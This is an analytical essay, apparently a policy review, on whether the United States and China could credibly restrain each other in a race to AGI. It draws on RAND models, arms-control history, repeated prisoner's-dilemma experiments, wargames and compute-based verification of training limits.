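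RAND's paper gives two reasons why a promise made now might not last. The first is a shift in power. A public pledge constrains a government if breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But a state with a decisive advantage might care little about its reputation, and an aggressive government could make the pledge, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. The second reason is that the state itself may change, either because new leaders take over or because the old ones want different things once they can dominate everyone else.

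Because of these problems, Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible instead of only discouraging it. Such a guarantee works without anyone punishing the winner, as long as the winner can't undo it. They consider escrow too, but class it among the more speculative mechanisms, some of which depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Measures that could begin sooner include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models, and changing who can authorise certain uses of AI.

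RAND finds it difficult to make a US promise of restraint believable in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States alone will obtain the new capabilities. Uncertainty makes this easier. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then trample others. The overall danger, as the rival sees it, is 12.5 per cent. Assurances that halve only the last of these chances reduce the danger to about 6 per cent, which may be low enough to avert a war. The promise also needn't last for ever if the rival expects to catch up.

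The same assurances are less useful for sustaining a limit on development. A state that is confident of surviving in second place may still want the commercial and political benefits of winning, so defecting to get ahead can remain attractive. Assurances also become harder to believe as AGI becomes more certain.

### Strategies that do not rely on restraint

Other RAND researchers have proposed strategies that don't require the United States and China to agree on a limit. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however AGI develops. The strategy is intended neither to win the race nor to slow it.

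In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller explain that the name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared a surprise attack that would disarm it. By the late 1960s, their arsenals were much more likely to survive a first strike, so leaders no longer had to decide everything at once during a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller hope that resilience against AI will have a similar effect. They compare the transition to shooting unmapped rapids, where much of the task is staying upright.

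A resilient state lowers G in its rival's compliance condition, because the rival gains less by reaching AGI first if it can't then dominate anyone. The state can do this without inspecting the rival or trusting its promises. It may also gain time to respond to secret advances, since a temporary lead would no longer be decisive. If resilience is achievable against AI that may be far more capable than the defender's, it addresses both Gan's shrinking window and the problem of punishing a winner.

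The strategy does less about an AGI that escapes its makers' control, because it concentrates on conflict between states. A country that had protected itself against a rival's weapons could still be harmed by an accident with the rival's AGI. Frelinger and Mueller also doubt that governments can do much to influence the pace of the technology. If they are right, a treaty limit would be hard to enforce even between rivals that both wanted it.

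The second alternative, called Freedom of Action, treats restraint as one option to keep open. In the RAND video *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026), Matt Chessen describes seven basic strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. Each depends on assumptions that nobody can yet confirm. Committing to one too early or too late closes off the others, so Chessen recommends building the capacity to choose later.

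Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the underlying September 2026 paper in the newsletter *Import AI 473*. The paper's recommendations include visibility into computing power at home and abroad, technology to verify possible agreements, and plans for responding to crises. One of its seven strategies, Co-Development, would go well beyond verified restraint. The United States would lead a group of countries, including China, in building superintelligence with pooled computing power and shared governance. If the partners really shared control, none could win alone, so there would be no separate winner to punish.

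The paper lists five uncertainties that should guide the choice between strategies, including how close the danger is and whether restraint is feasible. If danger is close, the paper favours strategies that buy time. But Sytsma and Moon's result implies that these two uncertainties are linked, because restraint becomes less feasible as AGI seems nearer. A government that waits for clear signs of danger before seeking an agreement may find that its rival has seen the same signs and no longer fears punishment. To keep an agreement possible, the rivals would therefore need to have verification technology in reserve and to agree on post-AGI rewards and penalties while both still thought AGI was far off.

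## What arms control agreements show

States have tried for a century to hold their rivals to agreed limits, so history offers some test of RAND's claims about detection, oversight and time. But there are few agreements to study, even though rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the cost of racing. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of its output, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

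### Why agreements are rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why rivals fail to agree on arms control, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let its rival inspect. But a team that checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

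In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. A round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. With a detection probability of q, and leaving out a small discount for later payoffs, cheating doesn't pay if

[λ + q(1 − λ)]S ≥ λ(W − V) − k.

W is the value of the cheating state's position once it has the new weapons, and V is the value of that position after the agreement collapses. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, since it forfeits the reward if inspectors find the project, or if the project succeeds and the new weapons become known. The right side is its expected gain from one round.

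For example, when S = 10, W − V = 40 and k = 1, a detection probability of 22 per cent is enough to deter a round of cheating that has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the detection probability has to reach 63 per cent. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, even certain detection is not enough.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that an agreement is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections reveal only whether each side is complying. They assume that the rounds in their model are short, so a state that cheats is unlikely to succeed before its rival can react. RAND's finding that verification weakens as AGI nears describes what happens when that assumption fails.

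Worries about secrecy can end an agreement sooner. Suppose a state could safely tolerate inspections that detect cheating at most 40 per cent of the time. With λ at 10 per cent, any detection probability between 22 and 40 per cent would deter cheating and be acceptable to the state. With λ at 20 per cent, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would have to detect it more than 40 per cent of the time, so the state would refuse them.

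Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in Iraq, in the years between the world wars and in the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, which did not include inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. The treaties held back naval competition until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

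The same powers discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. Factories that built civil aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit. Allied inspectors had done this in Germany after the First World War, and even the French admitted they had succeeded. But Britain wouldn't accept inspections at home, because they would have shown how poorly prepared it was and weakened France's faith in British protection.

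### A test ban without inspectors

From 1958 to 1963, negotiators tried hard to ban all nuclear tests, according to Richards and Zavales's *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). Instruments could detect distant explosions in the air, under water and in space, but an underground test can look like an earthquake. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, experts thought a good network could identify at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton disturbances. They expected the doubtful cases to prompt perhaps 100 requests for inspection a year.

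The two sides then haggled over how many inspections to allow. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, compared with the 20 the United States suggested. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, calling the inspectors spies. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again in a letter of 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the Americans wanted seven and the Soviets would allow two or three.

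If a cheat hid five tests among 100 doubtful events and inspectors chose which events to visit at random, three visits would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. Whether a 14 per cent chance is enough to deter a cheat depends on what the cheat would lose if caught, which seismologists could not calculate.

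In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a ban could also point out that it was difficult but possible for a cheat to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even Kennedy's administration was divided over how many inspections it needed.

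Negotiators got past the impasse by leaving out underground tests, the part of the ban that needed inspecting. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United States and Britain had proposed two alternatives in August 1962, either a full ban with inspections or a ban without inspections on all tests except underground ones. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that negotiators in Moscow agreed on a ban of the second kind in July 1963, after only 12 days.

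The treaty created no verification body, and each side relied on its own instruments. Fallout then dropped towards natural levels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But the arms race continued through underground tests. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making these tests routine. Some of the tests released radioactive material that crossed borders. Documents the archive published in 2013 show that both governments escaped public criticism over possible breaches.

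The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped to produce the treaty. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, from the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), credits the crisis with the first real push towards nuclear arms control. This partly supports Jeremie Harris's prediction that an AI disaster would drive two presidents to make a deal. But even after coming close to nuclear war, the superpowers limited only what they could already monitor. That fits RAND's warning that rivals in an opaque world may be unable to stop even when both want to.

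The exception for underground tests also suggests how an AI agreement might fail without anyone breaking it. Daley points out that reasoning models can become more capable without a new training run if they get more computing power when people use them. A limit on only large training runs could therefore shift the race to other uses of chips.

Stronger test bans took decades. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the superpowers negotiated a cap on the size of underground tests in 1974. The United States signed a ban on all tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

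### Counting missiles

A 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers failed, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, produced a similar agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which let each side monitor the other without inspections. Satellites could detect silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so negotiators limited the launchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses such precedents to design an AI treaty, and reports that many agreements also forbid parties from interfering with each other's monitoring.

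Monitoring improved between 1964 and 1972, but the military balance changed too, so either change may have made the 1972 agreement possible. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in an American lead, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers. If rough equality was essential, an AI agreement would face the problem Salib raises, that China won't accept limits that keep it in second place. SALT also limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. During the 1970s both sides added warheads to their missiles, which gave them more weapons without breaking the limit.

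Mobile missiles were harder to count from space. When the superpowers began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1980, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 solved the problem with narrower inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only one, the SS-20. American negotiators devised a way to monitor a production plant with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. They knew the Soviets could still hide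 some violations. The treaty is the best historical support for RAND's advice to invest in verification that protects secrets, since both sides agreed once they thought the risk to their secrets was small.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. Its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Such high limits are easier to police than a total ban, because 50 secret warheads would have added only about 3 per cent to either arsenal but might be decisive in a world without nuclear weapons. A side that cheated would have needed hundreds of extra warheads to change the balance, and inspectors would have had years to find them.

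Weak inspections can still expose a large breach if they continue for long enough. If each visit had a 5 per cent chance of exposing one, 18 visits a year would have a 60 per cent chance of doing so within one year and an 84 per cent chance within two. In three months, the same schedule would allow four or five visits and a chance of about 21 per cent. An inspection system that worked for missiles could therefore fail in a short race to AGI, even with equally skilled inspectors.

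Both treaties have ended. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, but didn't withdraw until 2019. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes how the United States and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the extension ran out in February 2026.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), whose researchers are sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. The five-year delay over the INF Treaty partly supports this. In the compliance condition, such reluctance lowers L, what a detected cheat loses, and better inspections may not make up for it. If AGI were only a year or two away, a five-year delay would leave an AGI agreement with no deterrent.

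### Cheating that inspectors missed

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

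The case fits RAND's claim that fear of a shared disaster doesn't stop every kind of cheating, but it doesn't show that inspections alone would have stopped the Soviet Union. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, because the United States saw little use for such weapons. A threat to restart it would have been weak, so the Soviet Union had little to fear from being caught.

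The discovery of this cheating didn't lead to a verification system either. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the plant around it may hold commercial secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for fear of losing such secrets, according to Belfield. The American government also wanted to protect its research on defences against biological weapons, and rejected the protocol in 2001.

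Iraq cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) even though the IAEA inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq declared. Iraq ran its secret programme elsewhere, and by the Gulf War of 1991 it had come very close to producing a nuclear weapon. The inspectors had checked Iraq's declarations but had not established that they were complete. Baker and colleagues distinguish the same two tasks for AI.

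The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, six years after the Gulf War exposed the need for it. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but only in states that accept it.

In 1991 the UN sent inspectors to Iraq with much wider powers. They still missed most of the biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the office that hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam. It had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him.

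American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq was punished for weapons it didn't have, and false alarms like this weaken the reward for complying. Coe and Vaynman believe the two countries would have avoided war if inspections hadn't endangered Saddam. That depends on their view that Washington wanted to remove him mainly because of his weapons programmes.

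### National authorities for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for the kind of domestic oversight in RAND's model. Each member must ban chemical weapons in its own law and set up a national authority to carry out the treaty. The United States passed its law in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote rules for companies. Governments collect reports from their chemical industries and submit declarations, which international inspectors check. Belfield's plan for AI divides the work the same way.

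Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. In RAND's model, oversight comes before restraint, but here the treaty came first and required every member to build oversight. A similar commitment could help two AI rivals that doubt each other, because neither would have to build oversight in the hope that the other would follow.

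The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against governments that cheat, since they run the national authorities that implement it. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later found that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice. Baker and colleagues report that no member has ever done so. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but Syria's case strongly suggests that members have had reason to request one. American law allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Even a government that supports verification may therefore keep its most sensitive sites closed.

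### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These agreements are few, and states mostly signed them when compliance was easy to check or when they had other reasons to want them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought military advantage as well as stability in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers also used arms control to preserve their joint dominance. The United States and China might likewise want an AI agreement that kept other countries behind. But if that motive made the Cold War agreements possible, their success is weaker evidence that verification alone can restrain two rivals.

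AI also has many more civilian uses than missiles do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and it is used throughout both economies and armed forces. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but inspecting a leading AI model might reveal a great deal about its industry and military. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. That could make weapons easier to limit, but it wouldn't slow the development of AGI.

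Others are more hopeful about counting chips than about inspecting models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Baker's argument that AI verification could become as manageable as nuclear verification if states prepared early and focused on hardware. A limit on computing power would avoid part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, because inspectors wouldn't need to know everything a model can do. But chips are harder to trace than uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips emit no radiation for border guards to detect, and that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has gaps.

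Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biological laboratories. The clusters are hard to hide because they are big, fixed and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Records of chip use could also reveal how fast a country could expand a national project. As AI gets better at analysing such records, inspectors could detect more cheating but also learn more secrets, so a state might share less.

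None of these agreements had to survive an expected event that might make it impossible to punish a violator. The closest comparison is a state getting its first nuclear weapon. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. Its weapons make attacking it much more dangerous, but they have not given it control over its rivals, who can still deter it.

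The superpowers' arsenals gave them similar protection, because each could still destroy the other after discovering a breach. Neither had to catch every violation in time. Daley warns that a race whose winner might keep a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. If inspectors found a secret training run only after the cheat had finished and copied the model, they might have no way to respond.

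## What players do in experiments and policy games

Economists can create a contest in the laboratory that both sides expect to end, which the history of arms control lacks. They pay pairs of volunteers to play a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round a die or a computer determines whether the pair plays another. The chance that the game stops corresponds to the arrival chance, h, except that nobody wins a prize when the game stops.

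### A game that any roll could end

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) ran eight sessions with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played anonymously through computers, met each partner in only one game and earned about $19 on average. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to determine whether the game stopped. Dal Bó excluded the first three games at each chance of stopping because players were still learning. In the remaining games, students cooperated 9 per cent of the time when the game was sure to stop after one round, 27 per cent when the chance of stopping was 50 per cent, and 37 per cent when it was 25 per cent.

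In the other sessions, Dal Bó told players exactly how many rounds they would play. These numbers matched the average lengths of the games with a die, to rule out the possibility that people cooperated more just because a game was longer. The table compares games of exactly four rounds with games that lasted four rounds on average.

| Round | Cooperation if the game might stop (25% chance each round) | Cooperation if players know there are four rounds |
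|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

When players knew a round was the last, they cooperated about as rarely as in a one-round game. By backward induction they should have defected from the start, but a third did not. They came closer to the theory with practice, as the cooperation rate across all four rounds fell from 32 per cent in the first game to between 15 and 21 per cent in the last two games.

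Dal Bó also tested the limit at which the grim trigger stops working. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and T the payoff from defecting alone. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if

h ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

With the payoffs of 3, 1 and 5 used earlier, this gives a limit of 50 per cent. Some of Dal Bó's students had payoffs that put the limit at 46 per cent, and others at 55 per cent. When the chance of stopping was 50 per cent, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first group and 19 per cent in the second. The formula correctly predicted which group would cooperate more. But at least one player defected in about four out of five of the second group's rounds, even though everyone in that group could have cooperated in equilibrium.

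### Practice and trust

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 players, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and stopping chances. The next table gives its estimates of how often players would cooperate in the first round of a game, for one fixed set of payoffs.

| Chance that the game stops after each round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
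|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| About 10% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners respond little to how long a game is likely to last. In their first game, a much lower chance of the game ending after each round raises cooperation by only 14 percentage points, but by the fifteenth game the increase is 61 points. This makes the results harder to apply to AGI, because states would run that race only once and couldn't learn by repeating it. Their officials may, however, think harder than students do in a first game.

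Results from experienced players also show that the equilibrium condition matters. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each person played between 23 and 77 games, and cooperation fell to low levels wherever it couldn't be an equilibrium. In the pooled data, 14 per cent of players cooperated at the start of the seventh game if cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49 per cent if it was. So RAND is probably right to look for conditions that make restraint self-enforcing, but rivals may not hold back even when those conditions are met.

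One reason is that the equilibrium condition leaves out what a player loses by cooperating alone. Suppose a state thinks its rival will follow the grim trigger with probability π and will otherwise race in every round. With the earlier payoffs, including 0 for holding back alone, following the grim trigger is the better choice if

π ≥ h/(2 − 3h).

To hold back, the state needs to be 6 per cent sure that its rival will do the same when h is 10 per cent, 20 per cent sure when h is 25 per cent, 50 per cent sure when h is 40 per cent, and completely sure when h is 50 per cent. If the payoff from holding back alone is −6 instead of 0, the confidence it needs at h = 25 per cent rises from 20 to 64 per cent, but the equilibrium limit on h stays at 50 per cent.

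Players in these experiments cooperated more when cooperating required less trust in their partner. By the seventh game, 56 per cent cooperated in the first round if being 50 per cent sure of their partner was enough to justify it, compared with 16 per cent if it was not. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where very little trust was enough. In two games with a 12.5 per cent chance of stopping, 86 per cent of players cooperated in one, but only about a third did in the other, where the loss from cooperating alone was about ten times as large.

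Two governments that only just satisfy RAND's conditions should therefore not expect restraint. Restraint would be more likely if a state had less to lose by holding back alone, and the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend might reduce that loss. The results also support RAND's warning about mutual doubt. In simpler coordination games, too, players often miss the outcome that is best for both.

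Rivals don't seem to need to like each other to cooperate. In games where cooperation was an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperating and a player's altruism, gender, economic training or attitude to risk. Most people seemed to cooperate so that their partner would cooperate later. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, players could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last. They defected more in the last round, where few returned a partner's cooperation.

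### Noise and forgiveness

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, tested whether cooperation falls when cheating is harder to see. Their players saw a number that depended partly on what both had done and partly on random noise. Across four versions of the experiment with 166 players, cooperation and earnings fell as the noise increased. However, players earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and more than the maximum when there was a lot.

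In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber published an experiment with 384 players and a different kind of noise. In most versions, the computer had a one in eight chance of reversing a player's choice. Both players saw the resulting choice, but neither could tell whether the other had meant it. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, cooperation was about as common as they would have expected without noise, or more common.

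The grim trigger would do badly in such a game. Even if both players try to cooperate, at least one appears to defect in 23 per cent of rounds, so the pair would fall into permanent defection after about four rounds on average. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) found that people use more lenient strategies when they can't see each other's moves clearly. This helped them keep cooperating, even when each player saw a different noisy signal.

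Leniency also delays the response to real cheating. Suppose a state responds only after two alarms in a row, and each check has the error rate in the 2012 experiment. The chance of two consecutive false alarms about an innocent rival is 1.6 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for a false alarm on a single check. But a rival that cheats twice in a row may win the race before the response comes. Waiting for the second alarm lowers the chance of a response before AGI arrives from 79 to 62 per cent if h is 10 per cent, and from 44 to 19 per cent if h is 50 per cent. Near the end of a race, states would have to choose between forgiving false alarms and punishing cheats in time.

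Responding faster doesn't always help either. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had players act as competing firms that saw only a noisy market price, and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. Reacting fast normally makes cheating less profitable, but this advantage disappeared when the information was poor. The theory behind the experiment suggests this is because players who can react at once may punish each other on too little evidence. Faster inspections would lengthen an AGI agreement only if they were also accurate.

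The monitoring in the 2012 experiment was good by the standards of an AGI agreement. A player who meant to defect appeared to do so 87.5 per cent of the time, and one who meant to cooperate appeared to defect 12.5 per cent of the time. That 75-point difference is more than three times the 22 points needed in the earlier example with a shared danger. The experimenters introduced the noise in these games, and players were not trying to hide their moves, so the experiments are better evidence about accidents and false alarms than about covert defection.

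### Games for officials and experts

Policy games put better-informed people in more realistic situations than experiments do. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduced Breakwater, a game about whether rivals in the AI race would attack each other's programmes. The attacks could involve military force, cyber warfare or other means outside normal peacetime conduct. RAND wants to know when rivals would resort to them, how beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks rivals take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

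Breakwater therefore addresses the belief that RAND's nearness result depends on. But it concerns preventive attacks, which can occur without a breach of any agreement, so it is closer to Root's sabotage game than to sabotage as a punishment. RAND calls its lessons from early plays initial observations and hypotheses. They can suggest how a sense of urgency might change behaviour, but measuring the effect would take repeated plays that differed only in how near the players believed AGI was.

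Another game, Intelligence Rising, models the race more broadly. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a group of academics has been developing it since 2019 and that players act as government leaders and company executives. The firms usually end up racing. They stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally, which is another reason not to rely on self-reporting. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

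The trailing government attacks to avoid losing rather than to punish cheating, which fits Root's model better than the grim trigger. The developers also found that several teams often reach transformative AI at about the same time. The 2025 RAND model always has exactly one winner, and if that is wrong, a small head start is worth less than the model implies.

The Infinite Potential games are more relevant to oversight than to restraint. In most of them, players advise a government during an AI crisis. RAND ran seven two-hour games of the Societal Warfare scenario between June 2025 and April 2026, and the players included former federal officials. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify who was responsible quickly enough to respond. RAND also found that identifying the source was a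 key need in another scenario, where rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack.

The players' difficulty in identifying the culprit suggests that the detection probability, q, may be lower than the quality of a state's sensors implies, because officials also have to agree in time on what the evidence means. However, the incidents the players faced were not treaty breaches, and a treaty with declared sites and agreed definitions might make the culprit easier to identify.

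After the Societal Warfare games, RAND recommended that governments gain more visibility into frontier AI development, for the sake of American security rather than a deal with China. This supports the idea that states want some oversight for domestic reasons. But the Chinese side in this scenario followed a script, so the games can't show whether two rivals would restrain each other.

Games with real teams on both sides can show how each side interprets the other's actions. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Laboratory experiments almost eliminate this kind of mistake because both players know which button means cooperation. States would first have to agree on what counts as cooperation. Otherwise,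 even with perfect surveillance of a data centre, one side could still be convinced that the other was cheating.

### What the two methods can test

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can change one feature at a time and repeat the game hundreds of times, so they can show what caused a change in behaviour. The weakness is that the players' situation is very different from a government's. In one of Dal Bó's games, a student facing a partner who defected could gain 12.5 cents by defecting too. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that scaling the payoffs up or down made no significant difference, but that finding covers only the range of sums researchers pay students. Students also don't have to persuade a legislature, an army or a group of AI companies.

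Policy games reduce that distance but usually lack a comparison group. If seven groups of officials are slow to identify an attacker, the cause may be the problem itself, the time limit or the way the organisers wrote the scenario. But organisers can run games as experiments, as the American think tank CSIS did in early 2023 with the crisis simulations for *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and CSIS varied how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. A similar design could vary how near AGI seemed or how likely inspectors were to detect cheating.

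The main obstacle to running these games is finding enough experts. AI players make it possible to run a game many times. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI systems play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, but they want researchers to calibrate AI players before relying on the results. Otherwise, the results of an experiment on the AGI race might reflect the language model's behavior more than governments'.

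Neither the experiments nor the policy games yet test the more distinctive parts of RAND's theory. Comparing the games that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled supports the claim that people cooperate less when they expect fewer future rounds. But within each game the chance of stopping stayed the same from round to round, so players never saw an uncertain end draw nearer. They also had no special prize to win at the end and no shared catastrophe to fear. The experiments therefore can't show whether fear of catastrophe deters dangerous cheating but leaves positional defection attractive.

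One laboratory result bears on post-AGI instruments. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which Fréchette and Yuksel had some pairs play a fixed number of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and then a coordination game. Players could have used the second game to reward a partner who had cooperated or punish one who had cheated, but their choices in it were largely unrelated to cooperation in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma. If states behave similarly, a general expectation that good conduct will be rewarded after AGI may deter little, and states would do better to fix the consequences in advance, as escrow does.

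Testing RAND's claims about domestic oversight would require a different experiment, in which each player can first pay to make its later choices visible. Researchers could give the two players different costs and then subsidise one of them. If RAND is right, the subsidy should produce more restraint when it goes to the player with the higher cost, but make little difference when it goes to the other.

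## Whether limits on AI development can be checked

In RAND's model, states can raise the probability of detection. Martin and Kelly are similarly hopeful in their second Just Security article that outsiders can audit limits on frontier AI. Whether inspectors can check an agreement depends largely on what it limits, because chips are far easier to count than ideas.

### What an agreement would limit

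Most proposals for checking limits start with computing power. Developers need a great deal of it to train frontier models, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

The treaty that MIRI researchers drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more computing power together outside monitored sites than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two openly available models of 2025, took four or five times as much computing as the treaty would allow.

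States that only want to slow the race could choose a much higher limit, which would be easier to police. The table shows what a secret project would need to reach various limits in about four months. It assumes an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling.

| Limit on a training run (operations) | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
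| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.14 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |

A cheater could break the lowest limit in a single room, but breaking the highest would take a site that uses as much electricity as a small city.

Under any of these limits, a state would have to declare how many chips it has, where they are and what they are doing. Verifiers would have to find the chips and check their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds a third task, which is to confirm that the results of a model's safety tests are authentic.

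### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Nvidia designs almost all the best ones and TSMC makes them. A country could also make its own chips and leave them off the register. China could still do this only on a small scale, since the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But a few thousand undeclared chips would be enough to exceed a low limit.

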